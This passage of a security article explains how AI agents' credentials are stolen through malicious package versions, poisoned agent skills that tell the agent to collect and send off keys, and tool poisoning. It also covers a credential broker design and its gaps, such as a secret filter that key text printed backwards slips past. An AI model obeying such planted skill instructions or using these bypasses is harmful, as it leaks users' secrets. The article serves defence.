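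A lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of each package, would have stopped existing projects from downloading the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it used fixed versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version. It also recommends a cooldown, such as refusing package versions less than three days old. Three days would have been long enough here, but the operator needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

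### Theft by instruction

A malicious skill can steal credentials without containing a program. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) uses a paper by the security company Noma to explain how skills differ from MCP servers. An MCP server provides functions, and a defender can log each call and reply. A skill adds instructions to the model's context, where their effect depends on the rest of the conversation.

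In the July 2026 campaign against users of agent skills, attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the copies were harmless until they had gained many installs, and then the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect credentials and send them off. The 1.7 million installs are the total for one family of skills, not the number of separate users. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* adds that Vercel and Microsoft took less than 12 hours to remove the skills Zenity reported, but that copies may remain on users' machines.

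The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports how often it found each kind of attack among the MCP servers and skills it had flagged as suspicious:

| Kind of attack | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model (prompt injection or tool poisoning) | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

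Tool poisoning means putting malicious instructions in a tool's description or other text that the model reads. 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

These are percentages of flagged components, so they don't mean that 22% of all MCP servers attack the model. They also depend on how Ox decides what to flag, and Ox sells security products. A scan by Snyk, another security vendor, gives a better idea of how common malicious skills are. Human reviewers confirmed that 76 of the 3,984 ClawHub skills scanned, or 1.9%, were malicious.

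Ox's figures also suggest that pinning versions offers limited protection. Ox found that 82% of the flagged servers were malicious in the first version it observed, so pinning that version would keep the malicious code. File restrictions would still protect stored credentials from malicious instructions, as long as they also apply to the agent's shell commands.

### From placeholder to filtered reply

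A credential broker is a separate service that holds a credential and makes requests with it, so that the tool never receives the credential. OpenClaw's egress proxy is one example. joe-b-security, in *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, describes a smaller open-source version, written as a proof of concept. Suppose the invoice agent has to upload each invoice to an accounting service. With a broker in its own process, the upload could work like this:

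1. The operator gives the broker the API key, a name for it and the one host that may receive it. The model and the tools see only the name and the host.
2. The uploader prepares a normal web request, with a placeholder in the header where the key belongs. It sends this to the broker, along with the key's name.
3. The broker checks that the uploader may use this key and that the request is for the permitted host. If not, it refuses.
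4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key in its own memory. It then opens an encrypted connection to the host in its own records, so a false address in the request can't redirect the key.
5. The broker removes any copy of the key from the reply, for instance if the service repeats the request headers in an error message. It passes the rest to the uploader.

The design changes slightly for a signing key. The broker can't send the key to anyone, so it signs the payment itself and returns only the signature.

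The operating system must also prevent the tool from bypassing the broker. joe-b-security's agent uses stored keys only if a sandbox limits its commands to local network connections. The developer tested four cases with a small local model. An ordinary request succeeded, and the session history contained only the placeholder. The agent rejected a request to a host that wasn't on the list, and the sandbox blocked a direct connection to the same host.

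In the fourth test, the model ran a shell command that printed the file of secrets, and the sandbox allowed the command to read the real key. The agent removed the key from the output before saving it to the session history. But the filter looks only for the exact text of the key, so a command that printed the key backwards would get past it. As UT Austin's *Protecting secrets* notes, restricting the file to its owner wouldn't have stopped the command, which runs under the owner's account. joe-b-security recommends a secrets manager for real use.

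The proof of concept also runs the broker inside the agent's process, where a malicious plugin could read every key from memory. It filters a reply only after the command that made the request has received that reply. An operator who expects hostile tools should run the broker under a separate user account, or on another machine, and filter replies there.

The table estimates what such a broker would have changed in each theft, assuming that it held all the provider keys.

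| Theft | What the thief would have received | What the thief could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains plugins | A placeholder, if users had typed their keys into the broker instead of the plugin | Make model requests through the broker while the plugin was installed |
| METR | A placeholder | Make model requests from the server until METR cut it off |
| LiteLLM | Placeholders for provider keys | Steal SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets outside the broker |
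| Malicious skills | Placeholders for provider keys | The same, unless file restrictions protected those secrets |

### Requests that the policy allows

A broker can't tell whether a permitted request is legitimate. Like the signing function, it can become a confused deputy. If it checks only the key, host and format, it will send a payment to a false account number supplied by a hijacked parser.

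The operator can reduce the damage with a narrower policy. joe-b-security's broker permits any request to the right host, so a tool that only needs to upload invoices could also delete them if the service accepts the same key for both. A stricter broker could limit the key to the upload function. For payments, it could check payees against a list, as a signing context can, and hold any payment over $5,000 for a person to approve. An attacker then couldn't add a payee, but could still get the agent to pay a real supplier's invoice twice.

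Tool code can also send stolen data to permitted hosts, as it can under Sandlock. joe-b-security's broker accepts requests to these hosts that don't use a stored key, so a malicious uploader could use the attacker's API key to copy the invoices to the attacker's account. The broker could prevent this by rejecting any credential it didn't add.

The broker is also a valuable target, because it holds many keys in one place. LiteLLM's gateway, which contained malicious code in both March versions, can serve as a broker for a company's keys to model providers. A company that ran either version could have lost all of those keys at once. It would then have to revoke each key at the provider, because deleting its own copy wouldn't stop the thief from using the stolen one.
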